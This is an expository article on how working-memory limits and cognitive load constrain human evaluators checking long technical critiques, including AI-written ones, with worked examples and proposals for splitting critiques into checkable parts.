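# How much of a long technical critique an evaluator can absorb in one session

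## What reading a critique demands of an evaluator

A critique is a written explanation, by a person or an AI system, of why a piece of work is flawed. The work may be a computer program, a proof, a scientific paper or a chatbot's answer. The evaluator reads the critique and decides whether the flaw is real. How long and intricate a critique an evaluator can absorb in one session, meaning one continuous sitting, depends a good deal on the limits of human memory, which psychologists have been measuring since the 1950s. Most of their experiments had people memorise lists or learn school subjects, so the findings apply only partly to checking someone else's argument.

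### The task

AI-written critiques now reach evaluators in large numbers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review at AAAI-26, a big AI conference that reviewed its papers in autumn 2025, received one. Senior committee members could read it beside the human reviews when deciding which papers went forward. The organisers labelled one of the five most common complaints in the written feedback "Excessive Verbosity and Cognitive Overload". People who rate language model outputs are in a similar position. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had online workers judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, some with an AI assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdict on the screen.

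For a sense of what such a critique contains, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, are useful. They asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 single criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and they reproduce one of the AI-written criticisms in full. It concerns a method for simulating how molecules move, and the argument goes roughly like this:

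1. At its core the method solves a generalised eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation in linear algebra, using a matrix that records how far the "training states" overlap.
2. The simulation keeps adding training states, and similar ones can make that matrix nearly singular, a condition in which the calculation becomes unreliable.
3. The submitted code hands the matrix to a standard library routine as it stands, with no test of its condition and no fallback.
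4. The library's documentation warns of errors when the matrix is unsuitable.
5. So a long simulation can break down unpredictably, and the paper's claim to a method that works as a black box is too strong.

An evaluator can check most of these steps against a specific source, such as a sentence in the paper, a few lines of code, or a page of documentation. Confirming them all isn't enough, because the conclusion also depends on the matrix becoming nearly singular in simulations that people actually run. The critique shows only that the code fails when given a singular matrix.

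Verifying a critique means determining whether an issue it raises really exists in the paper or the reviewer misread the manuscript, which is the question Kim and colleagues asked their scientists. An evaluator can learn a lot of linear algebra from a critique, or find it persuasive, without verifying any of it.

### Working memory, chunks and schemas

A person following an argument like this keeps its parts in working memory, the small store that holds and combines information during thinking. Everything else the person knows is in long-term memory, which has no known size limit. The best-known figure for the capacity of working memory is seven items, from a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed Miller's summary and the evidence since, and arrived at about four.

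The unit of Cowan's limit matters as much as the number. He counts chunks, and defines a chunk as a set of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with anything else in use. The string "fbicbsibmirs", an example he takes from Miller, is twelve items to someone who sees only letters but four to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory did not last, because ordinary memory tests measure several mechanisms at once. People group the items and repeat them silently, so someone who recalls eight digits may be holding three and rehearsing the other five. Miller probably meant the number as a rhetorical device. He was mainly interested in how grouping helps people remember more, and he suspected that the recurrence of seven was a coincidence.

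To measure the store itself, Cowan collected experiments that prevent grouping and rehearsal or reveal the limit in other ways. In some, people see a large array of items, or have their attention kept elsewhere while a list plays, so they have no time to regroup the items. In others, they repeat a single word, which blocks silent rehearsal. When asked how many objects are in front of them, people answer quickly and accurately up to about four, and more slowly or with more errors beyond that. When people had six minutes to name as many members of a category as they could, their answers came in clusters of about four. Across these methods, the averages fall between three and five chunks, and individuals range from two to six. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* summarises later experiments by Chen and Cowan, which gave a limit of about three chunks when rehearsal was blocked, whether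 the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs.

Psychologists still disagree about whether working memory has a fixed capacity. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a "slots" view, in which working memory holds roughly four items and loses the rest, and a "resource" view, in which there is no fixed limit but each added item makes all of them less precise. The difference matters little in practice for an evaluator, who will either lose some parts of a critique or hold all of them less precisely once there are more than a handful.

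*Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) reports a finding that may matter more. Oberauer had people remember lists of words and then tested them on one word at random. People made more mistakes on longer lists, but their wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words from outside it. They remembered the words but lost track of which went where. Oberauer tested only word lists, but if the same is true of arguments, an overloaded evaluator will remember that the critique had a condition on the matrix and a warning in the documentation, and will misremember which step depended on which.

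Long-term memory lets people get past the limit of four. A schema, which is a body of organised knowledge stored there, lets many details count as one chunk. Cowan cites chess research by Gobet and Simon in which experts differed from other players in the size of their chunks but not the number. A numerical analyst probably reads steps 1 to 4 of the eigenvalue critique as one familiar complaint. A biologist has to assemble it, and Cowan expects a chunk built on the spot to include only about four parts, because the reader must hold them all in mind at once to link them. Once built, the chunk takes up only one of the four places, and the reader can add to it gradually.

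### Cognitive load theory

Cognitive load theory applies these facts to teaching. Sweller (2023), in *The Development of Cognitive Load Theory*, traces it to an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1982. University students had to turn one number into another using only two operations, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69, while a computer did the arithmetic. The solution was always to alternate the two operations until the target appeared. Most students solved the problems with little difficulty, but very few noticed this rule. Sweller argues that comparing the current number with the target and choosing the next move took up working memory, leaving too little to spot a pattern in the earlier moves.

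In the theory that grew out of this, new information has to pass through working memory, which can hold little and only briefly, before long-term memory can store it. Those limits effectively disappear for knowledge already in long-term memory. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, give the example of the word "characteristics", which a fluent reader takes in as one element but someone learning to read English sees as a row of interacting squiggles. Cognitive load, the demand that a task makes on working memory, therefore depends on the person doing the task, and a critique that one evaluator absorbs easily can be too much for another.

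Load has two sources. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material, given what the reader knows, and grows with the number of pieces the reader must consider together. It changes only when the reader learns more or the material changes. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented. In the eigenvalue critique, the conclusion depends on both the growing matrix and the unprotected library call, so the load of considering them together is intrinsic. If the critique had quoted the code without naming the file, searching for the file would have added extraneous load.

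Some general accounts, such as IEEE's *Cognitive load*, still list a third type, germane load, meaning the working memory that goes into learning itself. Sweller says that theorists added it because the idea seemed plausible, and that no experimental effect ever depended on it. The idea also implied that germane load would replace any extraneous load that was cut, leaving the total unchanged, but many studies found that the total fell. Sweller and colleagues now use the term for the share of working memory that deals with the intrinsic part of a task. Slava Kalyuga and Jan Plass have also returned to two sources of load, according to NYU Steinhardt's announcement of their book, *Rethinking Cognitive Load Theory*.

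Support for cognitive load theory comes from many randomised trials, but those trials tested what students learned, and Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that many of them made no direct attempt to measure load. Researchers counted it in the theory's favour if a teaching technique derived from it improved learning. Sweller also describes how failed replications led to repeated revisions, which he regards as progress. He may be right, but the revisions also make the theory harder to disprove. The basic claim that people can hold only a little new information in mind at once, and more when they have relevant prior knowledge, seems safe to apply to evaluators because the memory experiments support it independently. The theory's specific recommendations about how to present material are less secure, since nobody derived them from studies of people giving verdicts.

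### How checking differs from studying

The students in these trials read a correct explanation to remember it. An evaluator's situation differs in four ways, of which two ease the limit on working memory and two tighten it.

The critique stays on the page while the evaluator works. Cowan excludes tasks in which the items remain visible during recall, because people can report the items they hold in memory and then take in more. An evaluator can do the same, so a critique of twenty steps is easier to handle than a spoken list of twenty unrelated words. A longer look also gives the evaluator time to form new chunks. But the page only helps with storage, and the evaluator still has to hold steps 2, 4 and 5 in mind together to see that step 5 follows from the other two.

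Needing only a verdict also makes the evaluator's task easier. The evaluator can forget the argument by evening, and often needs only part of it. If the critique's conclusion depends on every step, one false step is enough to defeat the argument, although the criticized work may still be flawed for some other reason. Accepting the critique requires checking every step. Aiming only at a verdict has drawbacks, however. The students in Sweller's number puzzles reached the target without understanding how, but they could see that they had reached it. An evaluator who reaches the wrong verdict has no such signal. And an evaluator who builds no schema from one critique gets no help from it with the next.

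An evaluator in a hurry loses much of the benefit of being able to reread a written page, because every look back takes time. In a baseline test by Jain and colleagues, 475 people without AI help rated about 25 sentences an hour, or a little under two and a half minutes for each, including online research. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours on 109 assessments, more than four hours for each paper with its reviews. That is probably closer to what technical critiques need, but it would be hard to keep up as a routine. In software, attention per line seems to be shrinking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, the median amount of code from regular contributors rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for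 changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes. Comments are a rough proxy for attention.

The most demanding difference is probably that the explanation may be false. A student can accept a textbook's step, fold it into the one before and move on, but an evaluator has to keep in mind the step, whatever in the work bears on it, and a running judgement of the steps so far. Cowan also excludes tasks of this sort, in which intermediate results compete for the same store. He mentions one where people compare each item in a stream with the item *n* places back, which stays difficult even when *n* is three. Four chunks therefore looks like the most that someone who is checking, not just reading, can combine at once, and the working figure may well be lower.

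Critiques are wrong often enough that an evaluator needs to check them. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study judged between 82% and 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, against 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. These figures are a little uncertain, because two scientists who judged the same criticism agreed about its correctness 86% of the time. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, sorted 283 comments that users of a public AI paper reviewer had voted down, and found that 38.5% flagged a problem that did not exist. The risk also depends on how often the work is flawed. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) considers AI reviewers that check short computer functions, explain the fault and propose a fix. It estimates that about 35% of their rejections would concern correct code if one program in ten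 had a defect, and 12% if three in ten did.

An evaluator under this pressure can save effort by believing the critique. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar pattern among 416 raters. In one condition, a model offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. On questions the model alone got wrong, the most common answer among three raters was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. On questions the model got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points, so the overall score hardly changed. The comparison was observational, and a rationale for an answer is not quite a critique. Jain and colleagues also saw over-reliance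 when the screen showed the assistant's explanation, verdict and confidence, and more appropriate trust when it showed only search results and evidence. Neither team measured working memory, so overload is only one possible reason. The raters may have trusted the assistant because it was right more often than not.

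## Estimating the load of a critique before anyone reads it

The person who prepares an evaluation session can estimate beforehand whether a critique is likely to overload the evaluators. Its length is easy to measure and gives a fair idea of reading time, but Cowan's limit of about four chunks applies to what a person combines at once, and a short critique can require more combining than a long one.

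Cognitive load theorists use a different measure, element interactivity, which is the number of pieces of information a person must consider together to understand something. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023) explain how to count it in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*. Their count depends on what the person already knows. They cite a survey that found 24 definitions of task complexity, only two of which took this prior knowledge into account.

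### Counting the elements

The procedure has three steps: list the elements, mark the ones that the reader must consider together, and merge any that the reader already holds as a single schema. An element is anything the reader has to process, such as a symbol or a concept. Chen and colleagues count 28 interacting elements for a beginner solving *a*/*b* = *c* for *a*: five in the equation, one for the instruction to solve it, and 22 for multiplying both sides by *b* and cancelling. For someone who already knows how to solve the equation, the count is one, because they recall the whole solution as a single element.

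Chen and colleagues count ideas in a prose passage rather than single symbols, which are too fine a unit for a written argument. For a critique, the natural unit is a fact that the conclusion depends on.

Take a critique of a banking program. The program keeps a cache, a stored copy of each balance that it can read quickly. According to the critique, the transfer routine checks this cached balance, which refreshes every five seconds, while withdrawals change only the main database. With 100 in the account, a withdrawal of 80 and then a transfer of 50 can both pass, leaving minus 30. A novice has to put together about six facts:

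1. The transfer routine allows a transfer if the balance it reads covers the amount.
2. It reads that balance from the cache.
3. The cache refreshes only every five seconds.
4. A withdrawal changes the database and leaves the cache alone.
5. The account starts at 100, and the customer withdraws 80 and then transfers 50.
6. The transfer happens before the next refresh.

A fact belongs in the count if changing it would change the conclusion. If withdrawals also updated the cache, it would show 20 and the routine would refuse the transfer. The routine would also refuse if the customer waited six seconds, and a transfer of 15 would pass harmlessly. The conclusion depends on all six facts, so they interact. The count is still approximate, because someone else might count the three amounts separately and get eight.

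A programmer who has seen this fault before has about two items to hold in mind. One is a schema that covers the first four facts, a check against a stale (out-of-date) copy. The other is the specific case, in which a withdrawal and a transfer within one refresh interval add up to more than the account holds.

Both figures are for following the critique, and verifying it adds to them. The database might reject any change that takes a balance below zero, or the transfer routine might reread the true balance just before it moves the money. Either safeguard would make the critique wrong, and a critic who had overlooked it wouldn't mention it. An evaluator who thinks of these possibilities must consider one or two more elements. The experienced programmer is more likely to think of them, so knowledge can add to the load as well as reduce it. *Rethinking pre-training*, an article about preparing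 learners, similarly notes that experts may explore a complex problem more broadly.

### Why length is a poor guide

A critique that lists 40 unrelated typos could run to several pages, while the stale-balance critique takes two or three sentences. The typos will probably take longer to check, but the evaluator can compare each one with the text, mark it right or wrong, and forget it. If the critic is wrong about one, the other 39 are unaffected.

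Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction with the periodic table. Learning all the chemical symbols is difficult because there are so many, but a student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about Cl. They call this task difficult but not complex. Balancing a chemical equation involves fewer symbols but is more complex, because the student has to consider them together.

Layout can also raise the count. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a geometry solution is printed beside its diagram, and the student has to search the diagram for each angle that the text names. They count about eight elements in this layout, but only two when the same steps are written onto the diagram. The extra six are extraneous load, a kind of load that whoever prepares a critique can remove without changing the argument.

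### How many variables people can combine

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how many interacting variables people can handle. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with the kind of data used. Each problem showed a bar graph of invented data on an everyday topic and an incomplete description, which participants had to complete to match the graph. A two-variable problem might say that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. A third variable would change how much stronger the preference was, and a fourth would change the third variable's effect.

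Problems like these are hard to solve one piece at a time, because the effect of each variable depends on all the others. To separate complexity from quantity, the researchers also compared a three-variable problem with a pair of two-variable problems, and a four-variable problem with a pair of three-variable problems. In each comparison, the two sides had the same number of bars and about as many words.

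Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five the participants did no better than chance. They also became less confident as the problems grew. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the study, quotes one participant as saying, "I kept losing information." In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warns that an overloaded worker may come to a halt or, more seriously, "revert to a simplified version of the task" and make the wrong decision. An evaluator who can't combine the facts about the cache might instead judge whether the critique sounds like something a competent programmer would write, and the verdict would look the same as any other.

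*Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* reports results for 86 people on an interaction task with similar levels. Of these, 75 got both answers right on pairs of two-variable problems, 65 on three-variable problems, 63 on pairs of three-variable problems and 50 on four-variable problems. Doubling the number of three-variable problems hardly changed the result, though people presumably had more to read. Combining the same sort of material into a problem with one more variable lowered the number both times, from 75 to 65 and from 63 to 50. Four variables also look less like a hard limit here, since 58% of people still got both answers right.

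Despite these results, a novice may be able to follow a critique with six interacting facts. Halford's variables all modified one another, whereas the facts in a critique often form a chain, and a reader can replace several of them with an intermediate result. Facts 4 and 5 give a true balance of 20 after the withdrawal, and the reader then needs only the 20. The hardest step is probably seeing that the cache still shows 100, which depends on the starting amount and on facts 3, 4 and 6. The total is therefore six, but the reader must combine at most about four at once, and it makes sense to record both numbers. Going by Halford's experiment, a step that combines three facts should suit most evaluators, one that combines four is risky, and one that combines five needs splitting.

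Halford's group has its own rules for estimating complexity in advance. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies them to a planning puzzle, says that the estimate should rest on sound knowledge of how people do the task and should allow for both splitting and chunking. It also explains that chunking hides how the parts are related. For example, velocity is distance divided by time, but a driver can read it from a dial as a single quantity. The dial shows the current speed but doesn't help the driver work out how speed would change if the same journey took longer.

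An experienced programmer who sees "a stale cache" can likewise follow the critique easily, but verifying it means unpacking the schema and checking that withdrawals in this program really do leave the cache unchanged. According to the same article, people generally use the simplest representation that is adequate for the task. An expert who recognises the fault might therefore accept the critique without checking it, although nobody seems to have tested this with critiques.

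The count also omits facts a person must keep in mind for later. *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* points out that these add to the demand even if they have no connection with the current step. An evaluator who reads a third criticism while still unsure about the first has an extra load that neither number includes.

### Flaws spread across several places

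Code review is a closer test of an evaluator's work. Defects in code can be local, such as a misspelled message, or delocalised, meaning that a person can find them only, or much more easily, by combining information from several places. The stale balance is delocalised because the transfer routine and the withdrawal routine each look reasonable alone. If combining information is what strains working memory, people with more working memory should do better on delocalised defects but have little advantage on local ones.

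*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) tested this with 50 software developers, 46 of them professionals. Each reviewed three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of them had contributed to. The first change was small, showing 31 lines of code with three defects. Two large changes followed in random order, one with 490 lines and nine defects, the other with 233 lines and ten. The researchers had planted most of the defects, and they classed six as delocalised, one in the small change and five in the large ones. In the small change, one piece of code supplies a column's new position followed by its old one, but another piece reads them in the opposite order.

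The median participant spent 84 minutes on the experiment. At the end, 45 of the 50 participants took an optional memory test, in which they memorized a series of letters and solved a sum after each one. The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare the test scores with the number of defects each person had found. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated.

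The tau between memory score and defects found was 0.24 for delocalised defects, which was statistically significant. It was −0.01 for local defects and 0.05 for all defects together. Cognitive load theory predicts this pattern, but the association is modest. If you took two of these reviewers at random and ignored ties, the one with the better memory score would have found more delocalised defects about 62 times in 100. The researchers suggest, from the scatter of results, that a high score was necessary for finding many delocalised defects but didn't guarantee it. Time spent reviewing (tau 0.44) and how often the person reviewed code at work (0.31) had stronger associations.

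Memory scores in this group averaged about 42 out of 50, with some people near the top of the scale, which may have hidden part of the relationship. The researchers also couldn't show that working memory caused the difference, because they had no way to change anyone's capacity and could only check for other explanations.

The participants found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones. Different changes contained different defects, so the researchers also compared a single type, arguments supplied in the wrong order. Participants caught the one in the small change 76% of the time. They caught the two in one of the large changes 32% to 40% of the time, depending on the defect and on whether that change was the first or second of the large reviews. Everyone did the small review first, when they were freshest, but the rates were no lower in the second large review than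 in the first, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the gap.

There is only weak evidence that overload explains this. If large changes overloaded people, those with low memory scores should have been affected most, but the researchers found no significant sign of this. They note that people may instead have put too little effort into the large changes.

Performance also changed between the two large reviews:

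| Average per participant | Small change | First large review | Second large review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 1.76 of 3 | 3.68 of 9 or 10 | 2.98 of 9 or 10 |
| Delocalised defects found | 0.76 of 1 | 0.66 of 2 or 3 | 0.68 of 2 or 3 |
| Minutes spent | 8.5 | 30.0 | 20.7 |

In the second large review, people spent 31% less time and found 19% fewer defects, so they found slightly more per minute. Only the number of local defects found fell, from about 3.0 to 2.3. Working-memory fatigue should have affected delocalised defects first, so hurrying seems a more likely cause. But each large change contained only two or three delocalised defects, so the study could easily have missed a small decline in how often people found them.

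Baum and colleagues also tested whether the order of the parts mattered. By their theory, a good order mainly keeps related parts together, and they gave people orders that were among either the best or the worst by that standard. People found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the better orders and 7.0 with the worse ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and in two of the three comparisons average performance was slightly better with the worse order. When asked which large change had seemed more complicated, 26 people chose the one in the worse order, 13 chose the other and 11 saw no difference. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants to test ordering properly, so the experiment leaves the question open.

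They fell short of 60 because 37 of the 92 developers who started dropped out, 24 during the first large review and 13 during the second. On average, the people who left had less review practice and had done worse on the small change, so the results describe the more capable and persistent reviewers. The researchers mention that 23 of the 37 were looking at a worse order when they left. That is roughly what chance would produce, since about 64% of the completed large reviews also used a worse order, because one group received two of them.

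The study also differed from ordinary work in that the participants didn't know the program, couldn't discuss it with anyone, and faced far more defects than reviewers normally do. The most important difference for evaluators is that the participants were searching for defects. A critique of the stale balance tells its reader which two routines to compare, which removes much of the difficulty of a delocalised defect. The link with working memory may well be weaker for someone checking a claim. It probably applies in full to whatever the critique leaves out, such as a database rule against negative balances, because the evaluator has to find that without help.

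### Objections to counting

The count depends on a guess about what the reader knows. For the stale-balance critique, it fell from six facts to two when the reader changed, and the person preparing a session may never have met the evaluators. Chen and colleagues accept that nobody can measure the contents of long-term memory precisely. They suggest relying on a teacher's judgement or a test beforehand. They also mention interviews and self-ratings, but warn that self-ratings may be biased.

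They also say that rough estimates are good enough for large differences, and that this is why most experiments in the field compare only very large ones. Rough estimates are good enough to tell a critique with two interacting facts from one with twelve. They are less useful for telling four from five, and Halford's participants went from struggling at four to guessing at five. In borderline cases it seems safer to count for the least knowledgeable evaluator likely to attend, or to ask a question or two first. For example, an evaluator who can explain what a stale cache is probably has the schema.

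A more damaging objection is that researchers can adjust the count after they know the results. Karpicke and Aue raised this objection in *The Testing Effect Is Alive and Well with Complex Materials* (2015), during a dispute about whether practising recall helps people learn complex material. Van Gog and Sweller had argued that it doesn't, after rating the materials in earlier studies for element interactivity. They had no numerical measure, and several of their ratings were "Medium/High?". Recall practice had failed to help in the studies they rated high.

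Karpicke and Aue thought the ratings of the recall tasks were backwards. Filling in single words missing from separate sentences was rated high in interactivity, while writing a summary or drawing a map of how the ideas connected was rated low or medium. Without an objective measure, they wrote, the concept of interactivity could be applied "on the fly to suit the authors' needs".

One suggestion is to use software that scores how far the ideas in a text overlap from one sentence to the next. By that measure, a text about black holes that Van Gog and Sweller had rated as highly complex was less cohesive than one about brakes, for which recall practice had helped. Knowing the experimental results can't bias the software's scores. But it gives a text the same score for every reader, and overlapping words don't show whether a conclusion depends on the sentences that share them.

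The worked counts that Chen and colleagues published eight years later partly address this, since anyone can now check the method against examples. But the examples aren't entirely consistent. Memorising the formula for the area of a parallelogram counts as four interacting elements, while memorising a much longer trigonometric formula counts as one, on the grounds that its parts can be memorised separately. A passage about a rare genetic syndrome counts as at least 16, although much of it is a list of symptoms that a student could learn one by one, like chemical symbols. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most of their examples come from well-structured subjects such as mathematics and that prose, the form critiques take, has had less attention.

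de Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, adds that difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of elements and their interactions. Children found one version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, considerably harder than another that took the same number of moves. Conflicting or ambiguous information also makes material harder. An evaluator often faces conflicting information, because the critique says one thing and the work appears to say another.

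The best way to avoid adjusting a count afterwards is to record it before any evaluator reads the critique. Two people can list the facts separately and then compare their lists to settle the count. Baum and colleagues did something similar when two of them independently classified each defect as local or delocalised and then compared their answers. If evaluators later do well on critiques with high counts and badly on ones with low counts, the people running the session should conclude that the method doesn't work for their material rather than go back and recount.

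Another objection is that estimating load this way ignores pen and paper. An evaluator who writes down "real balance 20, cached balance 100" no longer has to remember either number, and can reread the critique as often as necessary. Chen and colleagues agree that writing elements down reduces the number a person must hold in working memory.

Even so, the participants in both main experiments had their material in front of them. Halford's could see both the graph and the sentence, and they still did no better than chance with five variables. Baum's could scroll through the code and search it, as some did intensively, and memory scores were still related to finding delocalised defects. Notes also help only if the reader knows which facts to write down. An evaluator can take careful notes on every step of a critique and still leave out the safeguard that makes the critique wrong. Chen and colleagues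 point out that people solving a problem can record their steps but can't tell whether those steps lead to the answer until they reach it.

When a critique has many interacting facts, an evaluator who takes notes and has enough time can probably handle much of the extra load by working longer. Time was the strongest factor in Baum's experiment, although the people who took longer may also have been more conscientious. A high number of interacting facts is therefore a reason to give the evaluator more time, and a bad verdict is probably most likely when time is allotted by the page.

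## Dividing a critique into parts and ordering them

When a step in a critique combines four or more facts, the person preparing the session can split it so that the evaluator handles fewer at once. Researchers who study teaching call this segmenting, which means presenting material in meaningful parts, usually at the learner's own pace. They have found that people learn better from the parts than from the same material in one piece, and they call this the segmenting effect.

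### What segmenting does for learners

In an early experiment, students watched a 140-second narrated animation about how lightning forms. Some watched it straight through, while others watched it in 16 pieces, each with about one sentence of narration, and clicked a button to continue. As Mayer, Howarth and colleagues (2017) recount in *Applying the segmenting principle to online geography slideshow lessons*, the second group scored more than one standard deviation higher on a transfer test, which asks people to use what they have learned on new problems.

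The average benefit across many experiments is smaller. Cavanagh and Kiersch (2022), in *Using commonly-available technologies to create online multimedia lessons*, give the results of a meta-analysis that covered 56 investigations, 88 comparisons and 7,713 participants. It expresses each effect in standard deviations:

| Effect of segmenting | Size | 95% interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
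| Better retention | 0.32 | 0.20 to 0.43 | 67 |
| Better transfer | 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.48 | 56 |
| Lower cognitive load | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.39 | 20 |
| Longer learning time | 0.92 | 0.20 to 1.64 | 19 |

An effect of 0.36 means that the average learner who studied the material in parts did better than about 64% of those who studied it whole. The largest effect, which is also the least certain, is that those who studied in parts took longer.

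The reason segmenting works is less clear. According to *The effects of segmentation on cognitive load, vocabulary learning and retention*, pauses may give learners time to connect new information with what they already have in mind before they lose it. *The effect of structured stepwise presentations on students' fraction learning* treats a break as a cue that marks where one event ends and another begins, so learners don't have to find the boundary themselves. Learners who control the breaks can also set a pace that suits them, but this can't fully explain the benefits, because the meta-analysis found the same benefits when the system set the pace.

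Evaluators who read a written critique can already pause wherever they like, so segmenting probably helps them mainly by marking the boundaries between parts. Most of the experiments used animation and narration, which vanish as they play. Castro-Alonso, de Koning and colleagues (2021), in *Five Strategies for Optimizing Instructional Materials*, present segmenting specifically as a remedy for information that disappears before the learner has dealt with it, a problem that written text doesn't have.

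Mayer and colleagues' own experiment used material closer to a written critique. They gave 196 college students 12 slides on how to solve a mapping problem, with pictures on the left and printed text on the right. Everyone pressed a key to move on. For about half of them, each press brought up a whole slide. For the rest, it added one picture or piece of text, and the earlier pieces stayed in view. Students who saw the slides build up scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on the transfer test, in an analysis that controlled for time spent. So segmenting can help even when the text stays on screen and time is taken into account. But the same article cites two studies in which segmenting helped much less with printed words than with spoken ones, so the gain from dividing a critique is probably fairly small.

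Dividing material into segments may also bring no gain. In an undergraduate honours thesis, *Segmenting in Multimedia Learning*, Sheel (2020) had 234 students watch a nine-minute video about touchscreens in 1, 5, 12 or 25 segments. Average multiple-choice scores were 61%, 64%, 62% and 60%, and transfer scores varied just as little. Reported load didn't differ significantly either. The students rated the intrinsic load at only 3.3 out of 10 on average, so there was probably little overload for the breaks to relieve. Sheel also mentions another nine-minute lesson, on interpreting historical sources, where people did better with more segments, and earlier unpublished work in her own laboratory that found no benefit. Unpublished null results like that are a reason to suspect that the published average benefit is a little high.

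A critique whose hardest step combines two facts can probably stay whole. Dividing it would cost time and relieve very little.

### Where to make the cuts

The students in these experiments got lessons cut at changes of topic or between the steps of a procedure. A critique has a more useful place to cut, which is wherever several facts yield one intermediate result. An evaluator who has checked that result can carry it forward as a single chunk and stop thinking about the facts behind it. The list of facts from the load estimate is the starting point:

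1. Group facts that together yield a result, with no more than three items in a group. A result carried over from an earlier part counts as one item.
2. End each part with its result, written as a sentence that the evaluator can mark true or false after looking at the work.
3. Repeat any earlier result at the point where a later part uses it, so that nobody has to search for it.
4. Make the last part a step that combines the results and asks whether the critique's conclusion follows.

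In the stale-balance critique, where a bank's transfer routine relies on an out-of-date copy of the balance, this gives four parts:

| Part | What the evaluator combines | Result to check | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The cache refreshes only every five seconds. A withdrawal leaves it alone. | After a withdrawal, the cache can show the old balance for up to five seconds. | 2 |
| B | The transfer routine allows a transfer if the balance it reads covers the amount. It reads the cache. | The routine allows any transfer that the cached balance covers. | 2 |
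| C | Result A. The customer has 100 and withdraws 80. The transfer request arrives before the next refresh. | When the request arrives, the account holds 20 and the cache shows 100. | 3 |
| D | Result B. Result C. The request is for 50. | The routine allows the transfer, and the account falls to minus 30. | 3 |

The table splits one of the six facts from the load estimate, the amounts of money, between parts C and D. A novice who tries to take in the whole critique at once has to hold all six facts. One who works out the intermediate results unaided still has to combine about four items at the hardest step. Dividing the critique reduces the maximum to three, which Halford's experiment with bar graphs suggests most people can manage. The division doesn't change the argument, and the evaluator still has to check every fact.

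Dividing a critique into parts relieves working memory only when each part ends in a conclusion the evaluator can remember in place of the details. Smaller parts therefore aren't always better. If every fact had its own part, the evaluator would still have to combine all the facts at the end.

The wording of each result also matters, because a condition left out of it will be missing from every later part. "The cache shows the old balance after a withdrawal" is shorter than result A but leaves out the five seconds. An evaluator who used that version in part C would have no reason to ask when the transfer request arrives, and might accept a critique in which the customer waits a minute between the two transactions.

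### Tests with people who were checking

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested divided explanations on people who had to find mistakes. They analysed results from 125 undergraduates at two American universities. Each student read ten AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems, four to seven steps long, then judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, said which step was wrong. The researchers had randomly assigned each student to one of four displays:

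| Display | Correct verdicts | Wrong step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of simplified program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People gave more accurate verdicts and were better at locating the error with all three new displays than with plain text. Verdict accuracy did not differ significantly among the three, so the study gives little reason to prefer a graph to stepwise text. Time did not differ significantly between any two displays, and there was no sign that the new ones slowed people down.

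It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from segmenting, because the new displays also kept the problem in view beside the solution, added a summary of the important quantities, and gave each quantity its own colour throughout. Students who saw the code did about as well as those who saw text one step at a time, even though the code display didn't hide the later steps. That suggests the other changes accounted for a good part of the improvement. Someone preparing a critique can easily copy them, for instance by printing the relevant lines of the work next to each part and using one name for each thing throughout.

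Only one solution in ten was correct, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90% on verdicts, higher than the average for any display. The verdict figures are therefore very weak evidence about whether dividing an explanation leads people to reject sound reasoning. Real critiques have roughly the opposite mix, since scientists judged more than four in five of the AI criticisms of *Nature* papers to be correct. The figures for locating the wrong step are better evidence, because a student can't get those right by rejecting everything. The article prints the same test result for verdicts, location and time, which is almost certainly a copying error, so its statistics need some caution.

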